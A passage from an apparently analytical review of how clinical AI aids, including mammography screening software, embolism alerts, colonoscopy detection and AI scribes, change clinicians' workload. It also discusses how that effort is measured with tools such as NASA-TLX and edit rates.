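Practice affected reading time much more than the AI did. Radiologists in the second design were about 80 seconds faster per case in their fourth session than in their first, as they got used to the interface. This difference was more than ten times the effect of the AI. If every radiologist had worked without the AI first and with it last, the gain from practice would have looked like a large time saving from the AI. The researchers randomized the order in the first two designs and left the third out of their time estimate.

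The order in which clinicians see information also matters within a single case. Cognitive forcing requires them to answer before they see the aid's output. When everything is on the screen at once, they choose where to look first. Pharmacists using the simple display looked at the AI's output before examining the pills in about 42% of checks.

An experiment can find a time saving only if people are free to work faster. Hedman and colleagues showed each image for 30 seconds with or without the aid, so their 259 participants could become more accurate but not quicker. Agarwal and colleagues set no time limit and recorded active time without drawing attention to it, which makes their six-second result more informative. But their participants filled in a structured form with a probability for each condition, while a radiologist in practice usually writes or dictates a report. An aid that drafted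 the report might save time that this experiment could not detect, and would give the radiologist a different kind of output to check.

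## Screening trials and hospital records

A hospital or screening programme that adopts an aid can stop having a person do part of the work, which few experiments allow. An aid that removes a human reading saves work, but extra meetings, recalls and missed cases reduce the benefit. If an aid instead adds marks or alerts to every reading, it creates extra work and has to make up for it through better decisions or faster reading. Mammography has a long record of both kinds of aid.

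### Mammography software in American clinics

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998. A single radiologist usually reads each mammogram in the US, so the software added a second look without replacing any human reading.

Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed 222,135 women at 43 facilities from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities began using computer-aided detection software during that time. Their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and their biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which is within the margin of error. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

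A three-point fall in specificity means about 30 more recalls for every 1,000 women without cancer. At the Norwegian figure of one hour of a radiologist's time per recall, that is about 30 hours of work. Looking at the marks, at 23 seconds per mammogram, adds about six hours. Most of the extra work therefore came after the reading and would not be counted in a study that timed only readings.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software between 2003 and 2009 with 129,807 read without it. Specificity was almost the same (91.6% with the software and 91.4% without), and the detection rate was 4.1 per 1,000 in both groups. The extra recalls found in the earlier study had disappeared, but the software still showed no benefit. Among the 107 radiologists who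 worked both ways, sensitivity was lower with the software. Radiologists may have learned to ignore most of the marks, which would explain why the software had so little effect. Neither study assigned the software at random, so differences between facilities or patients could account for some of these results.

Early studies had suggested much larger benefits, partly because they tested whether the software could mark cancers on old mammograms, including cancers that radiologists had missed. A mark on a missed cancer helps only if the radiologist believes it. If the software places two false marks on each examination and correctly marks one cancer per 1,000 women that the radiologist would have missed, the radiologist has to dismiss 2,000 false marks for each useful one, so alert fatigue is likely. Test sets with many cancers hide this problem because they produce far fewer false marks for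 each useful one.

### One reader with software against two readers

British screening normally uses two readers, so the same kind of software could replace one of them. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reports the CADET II trial, which tested this with 31,057 women at three English centres. For most of the women, two readers assessed the mammogram and, separately, one reader assessed it with the software. The two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and the single reader with software found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with two readers and 3.9% with one reader and the software.

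Timings from other services give a rough idea of the net saving. Removing one 41-second reading, the Norwegian average, and adding 23 seconds for the marks saves 18 seconds per woman, or five hours per 1,000 women. On these figures, the higher recall rate cancels the saving, because it adds five recalls that take about five hours. If each reading took one minute, about five hours would still be saved. In a 2011 economic analysis of the trial, Guerriero and colleagues similarly found that the software would probably raise the programme's costs.

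### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used newer software and divided the work differently. It ran at four screening sites in southwest Sweden, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. After 19 exclusions, the groups contained 53,043 and 52,872 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

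In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University says the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. MASAI therefore removed some readings and added the software's marks to others, and its results cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

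The number of screen readings fell by 44.2%, which follows almost directly from the rule for assigning readers. If a tenth of examinations score 10 and get two readings while the rest get one, the AI group needs an average of 1.1 readings per woman, 45% fewer than if every examination were read twice.

Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, an increase of 29% (margin of error 9% to 51%). *Augmentation or erosion* also reports an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

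A cancer that screening misses but that surfaces before the next appointment is called an *interval cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial aimed to show *non-inferiority*, which here meant ruling out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result met the trial's aim, but it does not establish that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%", as AusDoc's headline claimed.

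Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The gain in sensitivity came mostly from extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had about 1.4 more of these per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 1.2 may be cancers that the next screening round would have found, in which case AI led to an earlier diagnosis. Others may be *overdiagnosis* (cancers that would never have caused harm). The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths. The distinction matters for effort as well as health, because treating a harmless cancer takes many hours of work and doesn't reduce the work needed later.

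### Readings are not minutes

The 44% reduction is in the number of readings, so a quick look at a plainly normal mammogram counts the same as a long look at a difficult one. The eliminated readings were second readings of lower-risk images and were probably quicker than average.

Combining the MASAI figures with Norwegian timings gives a rough estimate of the time saved. For every 1,000 women, the AI group needed about 884 fewer readings, which take ten hours at 41 seconds each. The interim recall rates imply two more recalls, which take two hours, leaving a saving of eight hours. Looking at the AI's marks and scores would take another seven hours if it added 23 seconds to each of the remaining 1,116 readings, as it did with the older software. That assumption is pessimistic because most examinations contain little suspicious enough to mark. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from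 the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which readers took 146 seconds per case without AI and 149 with it.

Several radiologists attend each consensus meeting, so the total working time per case is longer than the discussion itself. The Norwegian programme measured an average of two minutes and 12 seconds per case. To avoid underestimating the effort, Hovda and colleagues allowed five minutes for an average of 2.5 radiologists, or 12.5 minutes of working time. On that estimate, a method that sent ten more women per 1,000 to consensus would reduce the saving by about two hours.

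Even a large cut in reading time may free up little of a radiologist's week. Hovda and colleagues estimated that radiologists at Norwegian breast centres, which also examine recalled women and patients with symptoms, spend 9% of their working time on screen reading. Replacing one of the two readers would save 4.5% of their total work. By the same reasoning, MASAI's 44% cut in screen reading would save about 4%.

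### PRAIM: a normal tag and a safety net

The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, known as PRAIM, kept both human readers. It covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged some examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. Its "safety net" raised an alert if a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious.

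PRAIM was observational, and the 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and the rest in their usual software, partly because it had better tools for difficult images. This made the raw comparison unfair, so the researchers, some of whom worked for the company that makes the AI software, had to change their planned analysis. They gave most weight to radiologists who regularly read both with and without the AI viewer, and also adjusted for whether the AI had tagged the examination as normal.

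After this adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Per 1,000 women, there were 37.4 recalls with AI and 38.3 without, and 112.7 consensus meetings with AI and 111.1 without. Both differences are within the margin of error. The adjustment passed several checks, but unlike random assignment, it cannot rule out every difference between the groups. Detection of very early, non-invasive cancers also rose with AI, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, which raises the same worry about overdiagnosis as in MASAI.

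The two features require very different amounts of work per cancer found. The safety net showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 detected cancers. If each alert takes two minutes and consensus and recall take as long as the Norwegian estimates, this comes to about four hours of radiologist time per cancer.

In the AI group, radiologists also read 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged as normal. They sent 8,032 of these to consensus, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. If both readers took the average of 39 seconds, this work took nearly 350 hours per cancer on the same estimates, compared with about 13 hours for the Norwegian programme as a whole.

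These figures make it appealing to leave normal-tagged examinations unread. The researchers calculated from existing records that if nobody had read them, human readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. But no clinic actually left the examinations unread, and the researchers did not yet have the two to three years of follow-up needed to count the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

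### Replacing a reading or adding one

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial compared two radiologists with one radiologist plus AI on the same women's mammograms. The Korean study AI-STREAM added AI to a programme that uses only one reader, so there was no second reading for AI to replace.

| Study | Human readings per woman | Cancers found with and without AI or older software | Recalls with and without it |
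|---|---|---|---|
| CADET II | 2 reduced to 1 | 198 and 199 of 227 | 3.9% and 3.4% |
| MASAI | 2 reduced to about 1.1 | 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 | 2.2% and 2.0% (interim) |
| ScreenTrustCAD | 2 reduced to 1 | 4% more with AI | 4% fewer with AI |
| PRAIM | 2 throughout | 6.7 and 5.7 per 1,000 | 3.7% and 3.8% |
| AI-STREAM | 1 throughout | 5.70 and 5.01 per 1,000 | No significant change |

The meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) combined MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and found a detection rate 13% higher with AI, with a margin of error from 17% lower to 55% higher. It advises against using this figure because the three studies addressed different questions. Averaging effects on effort would have the same problem, since it would mix the work saved when AI replaces a reader with the work added when AI assists one, and the result would not describe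 any real service.

AI can also act as a third reader after two people. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) prospectively studied this arrangement, which ScreenTrustCAD had also tested. In ScreenTrustCAD, an examination with a high enough AI score went to consensus even if both radiologists had passed it. Two people still read every examination, so the AI can only add meetings and recalls. The cancers it finds may justify the extra work, but it won't reduce the workload of a service that is short of radiologists.

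An aid saves the most effort when no human has to read the images. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial of such a system in 900 people with diabetes. The system detected eye disease with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and no specialist had to check the images on the spot. At these rates, screening 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, would miss about 13 cases and refer about 84 healthy people to a specialist, which moves some of the work to the eye clinic.

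### Blood clots in the lungs: why radiologists came to agree with the AI

Researchers can use hospital records to study the same aid for years. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied an AI system that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Their data cover 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists signed from 2012 to 2024 at eight sites of one American hospital system. The sites introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted.

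Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they overruled it in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

The fall in the rejection rate from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned from experience that the flags were usually right, or it could reflect automation bias, with radiologists accepting flags they should have rejected. The rejection rate alone can't distinguish the two. If 12 of every 100 flags are false, a radiologist who rejects exactly those 12 is using the aid perfectly, and one who used to reject 30 was overruling it on at least 18 true clots. But if 30 are false, a radiologist who rejects only 12 accepts at least 18 false flags, and those patients may get blood thinners they don't need. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues acknowledge both explanations, and add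 that hospitals may have encouraged agreement to reduce their liability for missed clots. The software's interface also improved over the period, which may have made its findings easier to check.

Separating learning from bias would require an independent check of which flags were true, such as having a panel re-read a sample from each year. The overall rate of diagnosis varies too much to distinguish the two. The AI flagged about 11% of scans, so the fall in rejections amounts to roughly two extra diagnoses per 100 scans, while the monthly rate of diagnosis ranged from 7% to 14%.

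Follow-up scans help only a little in showing whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that the second scan showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot before the second scan. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan that soon, and they were probably not typical.

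Individual radiologists also differed widely from these averages. In the fifth year, some still rejected about half of the AI's positive findings, while others rejected almost none. Years of experience did not predict who rejected more. A hospital that plans checking time around the average radiologist may therefore misjudge how much time most of its radiologists need.

### Turnaround is not effort

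Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe diagnostic efficiency as stable because the average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis was about 3.6 hours both before and after the AI arrived. They sometimes call this reading time, but it is turnaround time, which includes the wait for the scanner, the scan and the images' time in the queue. Their data on the AI's use show that the typical radiologist took about nine minutes from opening a scan to completing the report. The average was 54 minutes, but some reports stayed open for very long periods. If the AI had halved those nine minutes, turnaround would have fallen by only about 2%. Reading effort could therefore have fallen or risen substantially while turnaround stayed at about 3.6 hours.

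Turnaround rose slightly, from 3.57 to 3.72 hours. It rose by 23 minutes, from 3.23 to 3.61 hours, for patients whom radiologists diagnosed with a clot, even though the AI was supposed to move these patients up the queue. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists reviewed flagged scans for longer. But 23 minutes is more than twice the typical time for reading a scan, so delays elsewhere probably explain much of the increase. The AI could seldom move a scan up the queue, because for the typical radiologist 99.7% of alerts arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan.

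Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also suggest that the AI may have raised productivity, because the average number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. But ten scans a month are a small part of a radiologist's work, and the number of radiologists signing them fell from 309 to 187, so each could have read more without working faster. The share of patients from emergency departments also rose, from 56% to 75%, which may explain why deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call mortality roughly unchanged, but the increase is too large to be chance, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the AI contributed to it.

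Sometimes turnaround matters most. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial at four stroke centres in which software detected blocked brain arteries and alerted the whole team by group message. Treatment began about 11 minutes sooner among 243 patients. Those minutes may save brain tissue even if the staff did as much work as before.

### Alerts that clinicians override

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, interactions and doses. These alerts don't replace any existing step, so each one adds reading and a decision. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies, in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts.

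A high override rate may reflect carelessness or be the correct response to poor alerts. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) tried to distinguish the two. Clinicians in the study received 157,483 alerts and overrode 52.6% of them. Reviewers judged 53% of the overrides appropriate, which implies that clinicians wrongly overrode about a quarter of all alerts.

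Clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. Clinicians therefore wrongly dismissed about six of every 100 allergy alerts and about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts. A hospital that knew only the override rates would treat the two problems the same way, but it needs to remove most of the allergy alerts and get doctors to act on the kidney alerts.

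If clinicians spent ten seconds on each alert, the 157,483 alerts took about 440 hours. Alerts also cause fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. A new alert therefore adds to the burden both by taking time and by making people stop reading older alerts.

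The German safety net had a similar override rate, with radiologists rejecting 52% of the alerts they saw. But the alerts appeared in fewer than one examination in 100, and one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. By contrast, *Augmentation or erosion* reports that about 88% of the alerts from a widely used sepsis model were false.

### Colonoscopy with the aid and without it

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks possible growths on the live video. This adds work to every procedure, but not necessarily much time. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it, and the time they took to withdraw the camera did not change. In a trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues,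 the rates were 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. Most of the additional adenomas found in Repici's trial were smaller than a centimetre. Removing these and sending them to a laboratory is passed-on work, and neither trial measured how many cancers their removal prevents.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. They compared those from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

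If the software caused the fall, this is evidence for Bainbridge's claim that people lose skills they hand over to a machine. It would also make net effort harder to measure, because anyone comparing aided and unaided work after the aid arrives would be using a baseline that the aid had already lowered.

Critics point out that the study did not randomly assign doctors or centres to AI exposure, and that other things changed at the same time. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired. *Augmentation or erosion* adds that the patients may have differed, and that three months is too short to rule out seasonal variation. The study's figures for procedures with AI give the critics some support. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients,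 which is also below the original 28.4%, although the randomised trials suggest the rate should have clearly increased. Fatigue or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection rates both with and without AI, but so could a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for.

The six-point fall, if real, could reflect lost skill, or doctors who are used to a prompt may look less carefully when none can appear. In the second case, they could recover quickly. The study cannot be used to determine which explanation is right or whether the effect lasts.

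Taken at face value, the figures imply that the benefit depends on how often the software is available. If it raises detection by 14.4 points when on, as in Repici's trial, and exposure to it lowers detection by six points when it is off, a clinic's overall detection rises if it uses the software in more than about 29% of procedures. With the 8.8-point gain in Wang's trial, the threshold is about 41%. Clinics that have the software in only one of several rooms, or often have to work without it, would have the most reason to keep measuring unaided detection.

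## Measuring workload and correction effort

Hospital records can show how many scans people read and how long each report took to appear, but they rarely show how hard the work felt or how much of it went into checking. To find that out, researchers use questionnaires, extra tasks, eye trackers, observers and software logs. Each captures only part of total human effort, so the same aid can appear to reduce effort on one measure and increase it on another.

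### Scoring the NASA-TLX

The NASA Task Load Index asks people to rate a task they have just finished on six scales, usually from 0 to 100. A higher number is always worse, even on the performance scale, where 0 means perfect and 100 means failure. In the original version, people then pick the scale that contributed more to their workload from each of the 15 possible pairs. Each scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, so the weights add up to 15.

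Suppose a doctor has just checked an AI-drafted letter and gives these answers:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 275 | 15 | 895 |

The weighted score is 895 ÷ 15 = 59.7. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and simply average the six ratings, which gives 275 ÷ 6 = 45.8. The weighted score is about 14 points higher mainly because it gives no weight to physical demand, which hardly matters at a desk and pulls down the simple average.

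Medical researchers often shorten the questionnaire further. A common three-item version keeps only mental demand, temporal demand and effort, and the doctor's average on those is 65. The four-item physician task load score adds physical demand and sums the ratings, giving 205 out of 400, or about 51 on a 100-point scale. The same doctor checking the same letter can therefore score from 46 to 65 depending on the version, so comparing studies that used different versions can show a difference in workload where none exists.

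The score also doesn't measure how long the work lasted. If a doctor rates five minutes of checking as demanding as ten minutes of writing, switching from writing to checking halves the time but leaves the score unchanged. The score doesn't show whether the work was right either, and a doctor who signs drafts without reading them will probably report a very low workload. People also know whether they are using the aid, so their hopes for it can affect their ratings. A single rating for a whole clinic session combines writing and checking, though researchers could avoid this by asking people to rate the checking separately.

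### Spare capacity, eye movements and heart rate

A *secondary task* measures workload during the work itself. The person does the main job while also responding to something simple, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main job leaves little spare capacity. The tracking task in Skitka's flight experiment served a similar purpose. However, the second task also takes up attention. Some people keep up with it at the expense of the main job, which few hospitals would accept during real care.

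Eye trackers record where people look and for how long, but people can look at something without taking it in. A longer look can also have several causes, as with the pharmacists in Tsai and colleagues' study. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond strongly to light, which makes pupil size harder to interpret when the work consists of looking at bright and dark images.

Researchers can record heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity continuously without interrupting anyone. These signals change with movement, anxiety and caffeine as well as workload, so they work best for comparing measurements of the same person in the same setting. None of them can show whether the person's extra effort went into checking the aid or into the original problem.

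### Observers and software logs

In a time-and-motion study, an observer follows people at work and times each activity. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) cites one in which American physicians spent 49.2% of the office day on electronic records and desk work and 27% face to face with patients. They did another one or two hours of record work each evening, which an observer in the clinic would not see. An observer can see that a doctor has a draft open, but not whether the doctor is checking it or thinking about the next patient. People may also check more carefully when somebody is watching.

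Software logs cover far more people at little extra cost, but their meaning depends on what the software counts. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Pediatric Hematology—Oncology*, for example, defines documentation time as active time spent editing notes. A doctor may spend several minutes opening a laboratory result to check a sentence in the draft, or phoning a colleague about a doubtful dose, and this measure leaves that time out. The paper's comparison also covers only six of the division's 29 clinicians, because the others used the scribe no more than twice. Logs are even harder to interpret when one person supervises several AI agents at once.

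Logs also record when a person finished a note, which measures turnaround rather than effort. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of 14 emergency departments, reports that clinicians finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for admitted patients and 6.0 hours earlier for discharged patients. It also describes reviewing, editing and legally signing the drafts as a new responsibility.

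### What translators learned about correcting machine output

Translation researchers have studied *post-editing*, the correction of machine output, for decades. One of them, Hans Krings, divided the work into three kinds of effort. *Temporal effort* is the time the correction takes, *technical effort* is typing, deleting and moving text, and *cognitive effort* is the thinking needed to find the errors and decide how to fix them. Time and keystrokes are easy to record, but researchers have to infer cognitive effort from pauses in typing, eye movements, or what translators say when asked to think aloud.

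The usual measure of technical effort is an edit rate. In the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), one edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a run of words, and

*HTER = edits needed to turn the draft into the corrected text ÷ words in the corrected text*

Suppose an AI drafts a 250-word referral letter, and the doctor replaces six words, including a wrong dose. The HTER is only 6 ÷ 250 = 2.4%, but it doesn't include the time spent checking. The doctor spent 60 seconds reading the letter, 200 comparing ten facts with the patient's record, and 15 typing the changes, so typing took only about 5% of the 275 seconds. If the draft had been perfect, a careful doctor would have saved just those 15 seconds, plus any time spent working out the corrections.

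HTER can also overstate the effort of correction. If the draft repeats a 50-word paragraph, deleting the copy counts as 50 edits and raises the HTER by 20 percentage points, but the doctor can spot and delete it in a few seconds.

A rate of zero is the hardest to interpret, because a perfect draft and an unread one both produce it. Researchers can separate the two with *seeded errors*, known mistakes that they place in some drafts to measure how often checkers catch them. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, a meta-analysis, records whether anybody edited the drafts in each study it covers, and for some of the simulated studies the entry is "not or unclear". A time saving measured on drafts that nobody corrected leaves out rework and possibly verification.

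### Which aids raise workload and which lower it

Gong, Bang and Lee's review, published in August 2026, covers 21 studies that measured clinicians' workload or burnout with established questionnaires. The studies included 2,885 health professionals in seven countries. Thirteen tested *AI scribes*, which record the conversation between clinician and patient and draft the clinical note. Three tested image-reading software, three tested decision support, one tested a language model that drafted replies to patients' messages, and one tested an app intended to relieve burnout in nurses.

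Gong and colleagues found moderate-certainty evidence of lower workload with AI scribes. For imaging and decision support, the results were inconsistent and the certainty was very low. None of the 21 studies used a validated instrument to measure the burden of checking AI outputs. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot show whether AI reduces clinicians' mental effort or moves it from writing to checking.

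The clearest example of added work comes from a German hospital where radiologists began using detection software for prostate MRI scans. According to a review by Gong and colleagues, reading time rose 47%, from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, while scores on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire did not change significantly. An increase of that size would add almost an hour of work for a radiologist who reads eight such scans a day. The questionnaire may not have captured the extra time because each minute felt no harder than before. Elsewhere in the review, they describe the increase as applying to complex cases, so it may not apply to every scan. They also report that diagnostic performance improved, which might justify the time.

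The other two imaging studies add little evidence. In one, radiology trainees reported a lower workload with a tool that supplied relevant knowledge, but the review gives no scores for them. In the other, 12 residents in Zambia rated their workload with a pneumonia detector at 1.86 on a seven-point scale. There is no matching rating for unaided work, so it is unclear whether the detector changed their workload.

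Decision support increased workload in some cases and reduced it in others. When an American children's emergency department introduced an AI model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the average NASA-TLX score among 40 clinicians and nurses rose from 43 to 57. Gong and colleagues plausibly attribute this to verification and alert fatigue, but a sepsis warning also leads to blood tests, treatment and closer observation, and the questionnaire can't separate this work from checking the alert. If the warnings were right, some of the added workload came from care that the children needed.

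In an Australian simulation, 44 doctors and nurses managed severe bleeding with either a computerised transfusion guide or the usual paper one. Their average workload score was 57.1 with the computer and 64.5 on paper. The 7.4-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is smaller than the ten points that Gong and colleagues treat as the smallest change that matters to people. Another simulation tested a guide for treating children. The results table in the review lists mental demand as 6.34 with the guide and 11.8 without it, but the review's discussion section contradicts the table by describing the same study as showing no reduction in mental workload.

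The results may differ because some aids replace existing work and others add to it. The transfusion guide replaced a paper document that staff already had to read, while the sepsis model added alerts to their existing work. Similarly, AI scribes replace typing, while the prostate software added marks for radiologists to consider. But the transfusion guide was tested in a simulation, and the sepsis model was tested in a working department, where false alarms, interruptions and other patients all add to the load. There are too few studies to tell how much of the contrast comes from the design of the aid and how much from the setting.

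Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 25 health professionals in Germany about AI that plans and carries out whole workflows. Participants expected less routine administration but more monitoring, verification and handling of exceptions. The interviews did not measure workload, but these expectations are a useful list of what a questionnaire on verification would have to cover.

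### How large is the relief from AI scribes?

Gong and colleagues pooled two studies to estimate how scribes affect scores on individual NASA-TLX scales. Effort fell by 1.29 standard deviations (margin of error 0.42 to 2.16) and time pressure by 1.46 (0.11 to 2.81). Mental demand also fell by 1.29, but its margin of error runs from a fall of 3.64 to a rise of 1.07. The margins are wide because the researchers' method makes a large allowance for having only two studies. A conventional calculation would have put the fall in mental demand between 0.93 and 1.65.

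The cautious method accounts for the small number of studies but cannot correct bias within them. Both studies compared clinicians before and after they got the scribe, with no control group. The participants in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* were volunteers recruited by their health systems' digital leaders, and they used the tool for 30 days. In *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*, a Californian health system chose 100 clinicians, some of them clinical leaders or enthusiasts for medical software, and only 57 completed both surveys. Gong and colleagues note that the health system was an investor in the company that makes the scribe. The overall certainty rating is moderate, but their summary table lists moderate certainty only for effort, with low certainty for time pressure and very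 low certainty for mental demand.

*Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load* (Hudson, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) reports larger effects. Forty clinicians used the scribe in one clinic session and their usual method in another, in random order, and completed three NASA-TLX scales after each. The combined score fell from 221.2 out of 300 with the usual method to 118.2 with the scribe, a reduction of 46.6%. Hudson and colleagues report a difference of 60.7% because they divide the 103-point fall by the average of the two scores instead of by the starting score. Gong and colleagues give 46.6% in their text, but their table mislabels the 60.7% difference as a reduction.

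The corrected reduction is still large, about 34 points on a 100-point scale. However, it comes from a convenience sample of clinicians who used each method for one session and knew which method they were using. One of the researchers also worked for the company that makes the scribe. The clinicians rated how the session felt, and nobody measured how thoroughly they checked the notes.

The smallest studies reported the most extreme results. In a simulation with eight psychiatrists, the total NASA-TLX score was 25.0 with a scribe and 461.3 without one. Psychiatrists who reported almost no mental demand, time pressure or effort may have done very little checking, and a wrong note could not harm a simulated patient.

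### Two randomised trials

The best evidence on scribes comes from two randomised trials. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to work as usual. The trial ran for two months, from November 2024 to January 2025, at one academic medical centre.

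| | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with the scribe | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Change in time spent in notes | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) |
| Change in task load, out of 400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |

The changes are relative to the control group, with margins of error in brackets. Only Nabla clearly saved time. If all of its 9.5% saving came from the visits in which physicians used it, they saved roughly a third of their usual time on those notes. But physicians chose when to use it and may have picked visits that suited it, so using it for every visit might save less than a third.

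The task load scale runs from 0 to 400, so a fall of 39.9 equals about ten points out of 100, and a fall of 31.7 about eight. Gong and colleagues appear to have read these numbers as points out of 100, since they report effects of 14 to 40 points on a 100-point scale and cite this trial among the sources. Converted to 100 points, the trial's effects are at or just below their ten-point threshold and far smaller than the effect in Hudson and colleagues' study. The margin of error for Nabla just includes zero, although Gong and colleagues list the result as statistically significant.

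The difference from Hudson and colleagues' result probably comes partly from how much people used the tool. Hudson's participants rated a session with the scribe, whereas the physicians in the randomised trial rated their work at a time when they used the scribe in about one in three visits.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes the second trial, which took place in University of Wisconsin health system clinics. All 66 clinicians eventually received a scribe, but random assignment determined whether they got it in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24-week study. This *stepped-wedge* design lets researchers compare people who already have the tool with people still waiting for it.

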